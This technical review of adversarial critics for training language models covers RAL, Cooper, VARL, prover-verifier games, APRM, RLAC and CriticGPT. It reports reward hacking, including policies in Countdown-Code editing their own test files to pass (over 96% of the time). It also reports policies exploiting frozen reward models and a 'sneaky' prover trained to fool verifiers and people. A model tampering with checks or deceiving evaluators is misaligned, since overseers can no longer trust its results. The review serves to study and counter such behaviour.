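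However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. The co-trained judge was a different model, Qwen3-14B. It scored one abstract at a time and returned a probability, which gives GRPO a finer-grained reward than a 1 or a 0. It had also trained on the 5,000 references, while Haiku saw only one real abstract per comparison. A frozen copy of Qwen3-14B with the same prompt and reward format would have been a better control.

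Haiku's prompt may also have contributed. When Bou and colleagues used the same model to measure how many abstracts were biomedical, they gave it a different prompt that explicitly excluded ecology and environmental toxicology, and Haiku correctly classified the abstracts as off-topic. A better training prompt might have prevented the oyster abstracts, although a generator optimised against any fixed prompt could still find another weakness.

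### Cooper: retraining on checked answers

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept a reward model up to date using answers that a program had checked for correctness. Their 1.5B reward model takes a maths problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and estimates whether the policy's answer is right. They wanted a learned model because Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, often fails to recognise correct answers in unfamiliar formats. On a test set of maths answers, 96% of those Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones.

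In each training step, the policy first writes 16 answers to a problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. Cooper then trains the reward model to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer is one from the policy that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant language model creates the incorrect answer by rewriting the correct one to reach a wrong result, and Math-Verify confirms that the result is wrong. Cooper therefore relies on Math-Verify only where it is dependable, and the reward model can still give credit for correct answers that Math-Verify would miss.

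The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are the averages of the individual benchmark scores. The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, which does not match the five scores beside it.)

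Training against the frozen reward model made both policies much worse. In the Qwen run, accuracy on one benchmark collapsed around step 120, just as the reward jumped to nearly 1. Cooper's reward stayed around 0.5, and its accuracy kept improving. So retraining made a harmful learned reward useful, but the evidence that it beats the checker is weak, because it leads by only half a point for each model.

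Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to updates that close loopholes as the policy finds them. This explanation is less certain because the incorrect answers in their training data come from the assistant model, so the wrong answers that fooled the reward model never appear there as wrong. Retraining may instead help by moving the reward model's weak points before the policy can exploit them, or by giving the reward model more training. Training the reward model on the same pairs in advance and then freezing it would help separate these explanations.

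The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% as it was updated, varying by less than half a point, so the updates did not damage its general ability to check answers. But the frozen model scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy still exploited it. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does little to predict whether a policy trained against a critic will find and exploit its errors.

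Cooper's scoring scale also seems to have stayed reasonably stable. It could have drifted, because the loss compares two answers and doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. But when Hong and colleagues converted scores above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0, average accuracy with Qwen was 57.9%. A badly drifting scale would have made that fixed threshold useless. Cooper has this advantage because its training data is tied to a checker, which also limits it to tasks that have a checker and reference answers.

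### VARL: multiplying the two rewards

A verifier can also share the job of scoring with a discriminator. Damani and colleagues call their version VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. The reward for an answer is

verifier's result (1 or 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. An answer that fails the verifier earns nothing, however human it looks, so the discriminator trains only on answers that pass.

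Using D itself is not the only option. The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), might seem more natural, because for an ideal discriminator they equal log(p/q), the logarithm of the density ratio. Here p is the distribution of the demonstrations and q that of the policy's passing answers. If a is the share of the policy's answers that pass, the average reward with log-odds is

a × E_q[log(p/q)] = −a × KL(q‖p)

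The KL divergence of q from p, KL(q‖p), is never negative, so this reward is never positive. Unless the policy already matches the demonstrations, it can raise its reward by passing less often.

The earlier source produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. If a policy's passing answers have the proportions reversed, the KL divergence is 0.83. Such a policy averages a reward of −0.83 if it passes every time, −0.42 if it passes half the time, and 0 if it always fails, so always failing scores best. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, does not fix this, because a passing B scores −1.39 and still ranks below a failure. With D as the reward, a passing B scores 0.2 and a failure 0. The policy then averages 0.32 if it always passes and 0.16 if it passes half the time, so its average reward rises with its pass rate.

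Damani and colleagues considered two other formulas that also keep the reward positive. The table shows the reward each formula gives a passing answer, depending on how much more common that answer is in the demonstrations than among the policy's passing answers.

| Reward for a passing answer | p/q = ¼ | p/q = 1 | p/q = 4 | p/q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, log(p/q) | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 6.91 |
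| log(1 + p/q) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| √(p/q) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 31.6 |
| Probability, D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

Only D has an upper limit. With the other three, an answer that the policy rarely produces can receive a huge reward and dominate an update. This matters especially in VARL, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a large reward produces a large update.

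Maximising the average of D still pulls the policy towards the demonstrations. For an ideal discriminator, the average is

E_q[D] = Σ pq/(p + q) = ½ − ¼ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the distributions match, so the average reaches its maximum of ½ only then. The case for D is theoretical, because all of VARL's experiments use it and none compares it with an alternative. RAL also uses the judge's probability as its reward, which Bou and colleagues chose for stability in practice.

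When the reward is the verifier's result multiplied by the critic's score D, a correct answer that looks nothing like the demonstrations earns hardly more than a wrong one, because its D is close to zero. This helps against answers that exploit a loophole in the verifier, but it also penalises a correct solution that no demonstrator thought of.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human repairs. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7B Qwen2.5 model from 50% to 65%, about as high as training with the verifier alone, and the VARL-trained model's edits were close in size to the human ones. The verifier-only model rewrote programs wholesale, against the instructions in its prompt, so the discriminator enforced a preference that prompting had failed to enforce.

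In story writing, the "verifier" was a frozen judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, compared each generated story with a human one, and the generated story passed if Gemini rated it higher. In the final evaluation, which used a different model, GPT-5.5, as the judge, VARL raised the policy's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's verdict alone did slightly better, but it narrowed the policy's style. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. This narrowing resembles a milder form of the oyster collapse, and adding the discriminator largely prevented it.

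Training was less steady when the discriminator read the full stories. The discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely, as in the earlier example of a critic that judges only length. The policy also won fewer of the comparisons judged by Gemini. In the main experiment, the discriminator instead read a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, so it could no longer use length to tell the stories apart.

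These descriptions also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the same frozen model supplied both the verdict and all the discriminator's information about a story. If the policy learned to mislead Gemini, the discriminator might not detect this. The evaluation by GPT-5.5 gives some protection against mistaking such exploitation for progress, but it does not prevent the exploitation during training.

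### Hacking a faulty verifier

Countdown-Code tests whether a discriminator can compensate for a verifier with a known loophole. The policy returns two files, its arithmetic solution and the program that tests it. The training verifier runs that program, so the policy can earn full reward by altering it. Damani and colleagues measured the hacking rate as the reward from the returned test minus the reward from the original test.

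The experiment began by fine-tuning a 3B Qwen2.5 model on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which altered the test. With the faulty verifier alone, the policy soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Its hacking rate stayed above 96% whether the weight on the KL penalty was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the rate was about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching that of a policy trained with the original test.

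The KL penalty is very weak here. If the starting model hacks in one answer out of a hundred, a policy that always hacks in the same ways has a KL divergence from the starting model of only log 100, or 4.6. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for a successful hack is 1. A much larger weight would deter hacking, but it would also limit legitimate learning.

VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to associate them with the policy. When they added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, a hack the discriminator had detected still earned the verifier's reward of 1, and results on this task were worse. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

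The density ratio predicts that hacking should fall, but not to 1%. If all hacks are treated as one kind of output, they make up 10% of the demonstrations. When hacks make up 90% of the policy's passing answers, the ideal score for a hack is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, which discourages hacking. When they make up only 1%, the score is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91, against about 0.48 for an honest solution, so an ideal discriminator would encourage hacking until it reached about 10%. VARL's objective would therefore not maintain the observed rate. That rate is lower than exact imitation would give, perhaps because the policy's hacks look different from o4-mini's or because training ended too soon.

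The high hacking rate of the verifier-only policy also depends on the setup. Bou and colleagues saw little test tampering in their version of Countdown-Code, where every reference solution was honest. They attribute the difference to VARL's initial training on solutions that cheat. VARL's results therefore show that it can suppress a hack that the starting model had seen and most of the demonstrations avoid. A hack that looks like an ordinary solution would be much harder for the discriminator to detect.

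### Why did only one discriminator teach correctness?

VARL's discriminator did not raise accuracy on bug fixing when it was the only reward, and Damani and colleagues found that it barely raised accuracy on Countdown-Code. RAL's judge also worked without a verifier, but it raised the average reward on Countdown-Code to 0.718 when the judge and generator were the same size. A failed solution in a valid file earns at most 0.2 on this task, so the generator must have solved about 65% of the problems.

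Judge size cannot fully explain why VARL's discriminator did worse than RAL's judge. Larger judges did help RAL when Bou and colleagues kept the generator and training settings fixed, but RAL's equal-sized judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, while VARL's discriminator had 3 billion.

Training length is a more likely explanation. VARL made one pass through 15,000 problems at 128 per step, or about 117 steps. RAL's 32B judge needed 4,000 steps at 64 problems each to overtake the verifier, about 17 times as many problem attempts. VARL's 117 steps were enough when the verifier was part of the reward, but a discriminator used alone must first learn what a correct solution looks like.

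The starting models and token limits also differed. RAL used Qwen3, a newer family with built-in reasoning, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer, while VARL used Qwen2.5 and allowed 2,048. A generator that already solves some problems gives the judge both correct and incorrect answers to compare, and a higher token limit lets the generator search longer for an expression.

RAL's judge also had an easier task than VARL's discriminator. Its prompt listed the rules and showed only the expression and whether the test had changed, and the judge answered with a letter, which a language model can do without extra training. The discriminator had to read both files and learn to use a newly added output layer. VARL's demonstrations included hacks, whereas a program had checked all of RAL's references.

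The choice of task cannot explain the gap on Countdown-Code, since both teams used it, but it may explain the failure on bug fixing. A discriminator judging a repair has to predict whether the whole program will pass its tests, whereas the size of the edit is immediately visible. RAL has no result on program repair.

Bou and colleagues tested two of these explanations, judge size and training length, but only within RAL. Neither team varied the starting model, the critic's input on Countdown-Code or the quality of the references while keeping everything else the same. Neither has reported how well VARL's discriminator performs alone after several thousand steps, which would most directly test whether its training stopped too early.

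## Are critics trained to find faults more reliable?

A critic trained to find faults has a steadier target than an imitation critic, because its ideal scores depend on whether an output is correct, not on how often the generator produces it. In practice, it can forget old faults, rely on shortcut features and report faults that do not exist. It also needs labels from outside the adversarial training, and it learns any mistakes in them.

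### A target that stays put

A discriminator's labels record only where each output came from, so its ideal scores approach 0.5 as the generator's outputs become more like the reference outputs. A fault-finding critic's labels record whether each output is correct, which can be checked against a known answer, a test or a reference text.

Suppose the generator produces an output z with frequency q(z), and a share c(z) of the labels for z are "correct". For a maths answer, c(z) is 1 or 0. With the logarithmic loss, z contributes

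q(z) [c(z) log D(z) + (1 − c(z)) log(1 − D(z))]

The frequency q(z) multiplies the whole expression, so it drops out when the slope is set to zero, and the best score is D*(z) = c(z). An ideal fault-finding critic therefore scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0 throughout training, so its scores remain informative even at equilibrium.

This result has two gaps. Like a discriminator, the critic can forget faults that the generator has stopped producing. A real critic may also be unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and would then score them by whatever features it can detect. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and 90% of the correct ones use numbered steps, against 10% of the incorrect ones. A critic that detects only the numbering would score a numbered solution 0.9. If the generator then learns to number 90% of its incorrect solutions too, that score drops to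 0.5, so the target moves again even though the labels are perfect.

A critic can't learn to find faults from a generator that makes no mistakes, so some methods train a second generator, or the same generator in a second role, to produce them.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used such a game at OpenAI to make a model's maths solutions easier to check. They trained one language model, the prover, to convince the critic of correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The critic, which they call a verifier, is a learned model that judges solutions without an answer key. The correctness labels came from known answers to grade-school problems.

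In an idealised version of this game, the critic moves first and the prover gives its best reply. They proved that this version has an equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the critic accepts them, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. The proof assumes that the prover can represent any mapping from problems to solutions, and it does not show that training will find the equilibrium.

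In each round of training, the team first trained the critic on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then froze the critic and trained the prover against it. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so the critic could learn earlier provers' tricks only from its training data.

Within each round, the sneaky prover eventually found incorrect solutions that the frozen critic scored as highly as correct ones, though it needed more steps in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the critics. When the critic had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round of retraining. Retraining therefore made the critic harder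 to fool, but these tests cover only three kinds of attack and a limited number of steps.

Training worked when the critic had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the critic had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A critic as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they had not tuned their settings for every critic size. RAL's judges, by contrast, worked better when they were larger than the generator, but RAL had no sneaky role.

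The shortcut problem appeared when Kirchner and colleagues changed the prover's reward. The better-performing reward was −1 for any solution the critic scored below average, so both roles had to be convincing first. The alternative was a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness didn't match its role, and otherwise equalled the critic's score. With this alternative, the two roles developed distinct styles, which a very small discriminator could tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their critic learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. With the better-performing reward, the discriminator was almost perfect at the end of the first round but near chance in the last.

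### Can people check the solutions?

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the research. After the helpful prover was trained against the critic, people could judge its solutions about as well as the initial model's, and it solved substantially more problems than that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

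In a smaller pilot, ten contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. This suggests that training a model to fool a small critic also helps it fool people. However, the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning would normally improve the contractors' accuracy, but fatigue could have lowered it.

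More recent work tries to avoid the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the answer and trains a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a critic can check it. The paper reports stable training and a qualitative improvement in legibility without a loss of accuracy. It leaves human tests to future work, so it is not yet known whether the translated solutions help people as the earlier ones did.

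*SPC* (2025) applies the sneaky role to single reasoning steps. A generator rewrites a correct step to introduce an error, and a language model then tries several times to finish the solution from each version. The altered step counts as wrong if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This method needs no human annotators, but it can mislabel valid steps. If a valid but awkward step led to the right answer 20% of the time, four attempts would all fail 41% of the time, and the critic would then learn to reject it. More attempts would make this error less likely.

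### Adversarial process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a method called APRM to train one as a fault-finding critic. A generator rewrites a correct step from a human solution. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the critic accepts it, 0 if the critic catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The critic's reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the critic's training data are correct human steps, and the other half are steps from current and earlier generators, to prevent forgetting.

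The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem was to find the probability of getting a 2 on the second roll of a die whose faces change after the first. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it calculated both conditional probabilities correctly, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4. Weighting them by how likely each case is gives the right answer, 2/9.

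Juneja and colleagues then used the critic to guide other language models through mathematics problems, choosing each step from up to five candidates. Their strongest trained baseline was ReST-MCTS, a process reward model whose training data come from a tree search over possible solutions. The table gives unweighted averages of the scores they report on five benchmarks.

| Model solving the problems | With ReST-MCTS | With APRM | Gain |
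|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 83.3% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 points |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 79.9% | 81.8% | 1.9 points |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 51.0% | 52.9% | 1.8 points |

The paper's individual scores give an average gain of 2.3 points, not the 3.4 points it claims. For the 27B Gemma model, its printed averages put APRM 12.6 points ahead, although APRM leads by at most 6.4 points on any single benchmark. The pattern of gains is still encouraging. APRM never beat ReST-MCTS on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, but it led by 3.7 to 6.4 points on the less familiar OlympiadBench. It also led by 1.2 to 1.7 points on SciBench, a set of university science problems, though the smallest solver did better on SciBench with Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that needs no trained critic.

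APRM also worked as a training reward. When Juneja and colleagues trained the 12B Gemma model with GRPO, it averaged 56.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks with APRM, 52.5% with ReST-MCTS and 49.8% with a reward for correct final answers. This experiment tested the finished critic on a model that had not been its opponent, so it is stronger evidence of the critic's validity than of the game's stability.

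The critic still missed some errors, especially theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. For example, it accepted a proof that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate. A critic trained this way practices only on errors the generator can produce, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely managed to produce errors of this kind.

### The convergence theorem

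Juneja and colleagues also claim that their game converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, so the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They penalise each player for drifting from its starting policy and reward it for keeping its outputs varied. These terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, so each player has a single best reply to any fixed opponent. They then assume that the whole game is strongly monotone, the condition under which optimistic updates converge.

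That step does not hold in general. Suppose one player controls x and maximises −x²/2 + 3xy, while the other controls y and maximises −y²/2 + 3xy. Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number. But at x = y = 0.1, both slopes are −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so both players increase their numbers. This makes the slopes larger, and the players move away from the equilibrium at zero without limit. If the second player's coupling term were −3xy, the two coupling terms would cancel when the objectives are added, and small enough steps would converge. This cancellation happens in zero-sum games, but Juneja and colleagues emphasise that their game is not zero-sum. The penalties would have to outweigh the coupling, and the proof does not show that they do.

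Language-model training also violates other assumptions of the proof. The objectives are concave in the probabilities of outputs, but training changes network weights, and the objectives are not generally concave in those. The proof needs gradients that change at a bounded rate, but the penalties involve logarithms of probabilities, which change at an unbounded rate as a probability approaches zero. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while the runs used sampled ones and updated the players in alternating blocks of five steps. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that gradient training may not find the equilibrium, and they do not claim to have found it.

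In experiments with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the full method averaged 84.7% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 78.7% without optimistic updates and 80.4% without the reward for variety. Both techniques therefore seem to help, but higher final accuracy is not evidence of convergence.

### RLAC: one suspected error at a time

*RLAC* (2025), short for "Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic", has the critic name a specific error and an outside validator check whether it is real. For a biography, the critic flags a claim as false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic writes a test, and the validator runs it. The critic wins if the output fails the check; otherwise the generator wins.

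The aim is an output with no faults, so an output's true reward is 1 if it passes every possible check and 0 otherwise. Checking everything takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for most programs. A single random check takes little work, but it would find the one false statement in a 25-fact biography only 4% of the time. An ideal critic would find it every time with a single check. If an actual critic finds a fault in a flawed output with probability h, that output still receives the full reward with probability 1 − h. Correcting the output therefore raises the generator's expected reward by only h, so the training signal weakens as the critic gets worse.

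Training with RLAC raised the share of correct facts in an 8B Qwen3 model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used 5.7 times as many validator calls. On code, RLAC raised a 7B model's average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests. The lead is small, but RLAC used about a tenth of the training problems.

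To test whether the critic had to keep learning, the developers froze it in a run with a 4B model.

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the generator's facts are correct. The developers dismiss this gain as superficial because the generator wrote fewer facts. But it also wrote fewer false ones, so which critic is better depends on whether a reader values detail or accuracy.

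The critics' own success rates are stronger evidence for retraining. Late in training, only about 19% of the facts the frozen critic picked were wrong. About 17.5% of all the facts in that generator's test biographies were wrong, so the critic did little better than picking at random. The co-trained critic was right about 40% of the time, when about 18% of its generator's facts were wrong. These comparisons are rough because the picks and the test biographies may come from different topics.

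The code experiment supports the same conclusion. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Having fewer errors left to find cannot explain why only the frozen critic's rate dropped so far, because the generator trained against the co-trained critic ended up more accurate (93.3% against 92.1% on a programming benchmark).

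### False alarms

CriticGPT was an early demonstration that critics which find more real faults may also invent more. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this OpenAI model to write critiques of code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the team could check the critiques against known faults. The contractors also ranked the critiques, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model for the critic. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were good without a known bug to refer to.

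CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code, and when the errors were naturally occurring, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

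In the more recent RLAC paper, if the co-trained critic was right about 40% of the time, about 60% of the errors it reported were false alarms. But its task differed from CriticGPT's, because it had to name a suspect fact even in a good biography, while CriticGPT could vary how many problems it reported. RLAC's false alarms also do less damage, because the validator rejects them before they affect the reward. The share of correct facts still fell from 65.3% to 64.1% early in training, which the developers attribute to the critic not yet having learned to find obvious errors.

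False alarms become a bigger problem as the generator improves. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half the programs are faulty, 82% of its flags are correct. If the generator improves until only 5% are faulty, 19% are correct, even though the critic's error rates have not changed. A fault-finding critic can therefore remain informative at equilibrium while most of its warnings are wrong. If those warnings feed into the reward without an outside check, the generator will learn to avoid whatever triggers them, including correct code.

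### Wrong or missing labels

Random mistakes in the labels weaken training but do not reverse it. If a validator gives the wrong verdict with probability e, an output with a true reward of r earns e + (1 − 2e)r on average. With 10% errors, a correct output averages 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, so the correct output still earns more. With 50% errors, both average 0.5 and the generator has nothing to learn from. The RLAC paper tested this extreme by making the validator's verdicts random. The share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model. The paper describes this as destabilised training, but an uninformative reward might also produce such a small drop.

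Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the generator can learn to exploit them, as the verifier-only policy in the VARL experiments did by editing its own tests. Retraining the critic does not fix these mistakes, because the critic is rewarded for matching the same faulty labels.

APRM's labels carry this risk. It uses a set of rules to label rewritten steps as wrong, largely by checking how they differ from the human step in features such as the algebra, numbers and named quantities. A valid step that uses a different method can differ in all of these. The rule as printed also counts a step as wrong only if it fails every check, including those for illegal algebra and mismatched units. It would not count "7 × 8 = 54" as an error, so the program may use a looser rule. The critic agreed with human labels better than the baselines did, which suggests that APRM's labels were useful overall,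 but they could still contain systematic errors.

Where no labels exist, developers have to hope that a critic trained on checkable tasks will also work on others. Kirchner and colleagues raise this possibility but tested only grade-school maths. McAleese and colleagues found some evidence for it in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The contractors who confirmed the problems had also just read CriticGPT's arguments, and there was no answer key to show how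 many of them it had misled.

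## Which stabilisation methods carry over to imitation learning and language models?

Replay buffers and comparison with a reference answer have the best experimental support of the remedies tried on language models. Gradient penalties, which stabilise training for many image generators, also help in simulated control, but they have less to act on when the generator writes text. Warm-up helps some critics but seems unnecessary for others. Recent training recipes also include pausing a critic when it is too accurate or averaging the critic's weights, but there is little evidence for either.

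### What GANs share with reinforcement learning

In 2016, Pfau and Vinyals compared the techniques used to stabilise GANs with those used for actor-critic methods, in which a policy learns from a value estimator. They showed that a GAN is a special case of an actor-critic method, with the generator as the policy and the discriminator as the value estimator. This mapping holds only in their one-step environment, where the policy observes nothing and cannot change the reward. The value estimator must also minimise the discriminator's logarithmic loss instead of the usual squared error.

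GAIL and the language-model methods do not meet this condition. Their reward is the critic's score for the policy's output, so the policy can change the reward. The comparison is still useful because in both fields each network has to learn while the other keeps changing.

According to Pfau and Vinyals, GAN developers and reinforcement-learning researchers both used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, and both sometimes paused training one network while the other caught up. GAN developers also used label smoothing, which trains the discriminator towards a target such as 0.9 instead of 1, and minibatch discrimination, which lets it compare several images and detect repetition. Reinforcement-learning researchers used replay buffers and target networks (slowly updated copies of the value estimator). Language-model developers have since adopted both for adversarial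 critics.

A borrowed method may serve a different purpose in adversarial training, however. A replay buffer lets the value estimator in ordinary reinforcement learning reuse old experience, whereas in adversarial training it keeps the critic training on outputs that the generator no longer produces. Target networks were designed for a policy and a value estimator with compatible objectives. When two networks are adversaries, slowing one of them down can make their oscillations larger.

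### Limiting the slope of the reward in control

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is All You Need to Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied versions of GAIL that reuse old experience to save simulator time. They concluded that these versions perform well only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope stays below some limit. They imposed this limit with a gradient penalty on the discriminator.

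The slope matters here even though the policy cannot backpropagate through the simulator. The discriminator's score trains a value estimator, and the policy then follows the value estimator's slope with respect to the action. Suppose the reward changes by at most δ for each unit of change in the situation and action. Suppose also that one step of the policy and simulator together multiplies any difference by at most C, and that each step into the future discounts rewards by γ. A unit of difference now can then change the total reward by at most

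δ + δγC + δ(γC)² + … = δ/(1 − γC)

as long as γC is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and C = 0.9, the value estimator's ideal slope is at most about 9.2δ. If δ has no limit, neither does this slope, and a tiny change in the action can produce a huge policy gradient.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader comparison, implementing more than 50 design choices in one framework and training over 500,000 agents. Restraining the discriminator helped, but ordinary techniques from supervised learning, such as dropout and weight decay, often did about as well as gradient penalties. A critic for control may therefore need some restraint, but not an explicit limit on its slope. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' GAN experiment, a plain penalty on large weights produced much of the improvement that preserving old knowledge did.

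Orsini and colleagues also found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones, so a method that works with agent demonstrations may fail with human ones. The same may be true of language models. GAD's references came from GPT-5-Chat, and RARO trained steadily on mathematics but oscillated on poems by human authors. Mathematics and poetry differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

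### Why gradient penalties do less for text

A gradient penalty limits the slope that an image generator follows, but a language model trained with GRPO receives only the critic's scores.

A developer could still measure the critic's slope with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the critic. But the policy produces only whole tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points. A critic can be almost flat around each point and still give very different scores to two answers that differ by one word. To prevent this, the penalty would have to limit the slope everywhere between tokens' embeddings, including at points that correspond to no text.

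GRPO can also cancel the penalty's effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If a critic gives four answers the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a penalty flattens these to 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, both sets produce the same advantages. The penalty affects the policy only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing. In the Dirac-GAN, by contrast, the penalty stops the circling because a flatter critic moves the generator less.

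This argument is weaker for RARO and VARL because neither divides by the standard deviation, so smaller differences in reward produce smaller updates. None of RARO, VARL and GAD lists a gradient penalty among its stabilisers. Cai and colleagues use weight decay of 0.01, but with a learning rate of one in a million it shrinks the weights by only about 0.001% in 1,000 steps, too little to restrain the critic.

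### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues provide the most carefully controlled test of replay. They modified GAD to keep earlier student answers, which they call persistent negatives because the discriminator learns to give them low scores. A buffer stores each old answer with its prompt and the teacher's answer, and holds 4,096 of these comparisons, enough to cover the last 16 training steps. Once the buffer is full, half of each discriminator batch comes from it and half from the student's newest answers. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator gets no more training than in plain GAD. GRPO still updates the student only on new answers.

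The buffer changes the score that the discriminator is trying to learn. With plain GAD, the ideal score is log(p/q) plus a constant, where p is how often the teacher gives an answer and q is how often the current student does. If a share ρ of the student answers comes from the buffer, where the answer has frequency h, the ideal score becomes

log(p/m), with m = (1 − ρ)q + ρh

In the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the reverse. Without a buffer, the gap between the ideal scores is log 16, or about 2.77.

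Now suppose that recent students gave each answer half of the time and that ρ = 0.5. The mixture contains A with frequency 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 and B with frequency 0.65. The gap falls to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

A is still the better answer, but the discriminator reacts less strongly to a student that has temporarily stopped giving it.

With only two possible answers, this smaller gap would not affect GRPO, because GRPO rescales any gap to the same size. But Ma and colleagues point out that real prompts have many possible answers and that the buffer changes some gaps more than others. Their example is a student that shifts from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals. The table adds illustrative frequencies to this example and shows the advantages an ideal discriminator would produce for a group with one answer of each type.

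| Answer | Teacher | Current student | Earlier students | Advantage without buffer | Advantage with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Hallucinated | 10% | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| Refusal | 10% | 70% | 10% | −1.29 | −0.71 |

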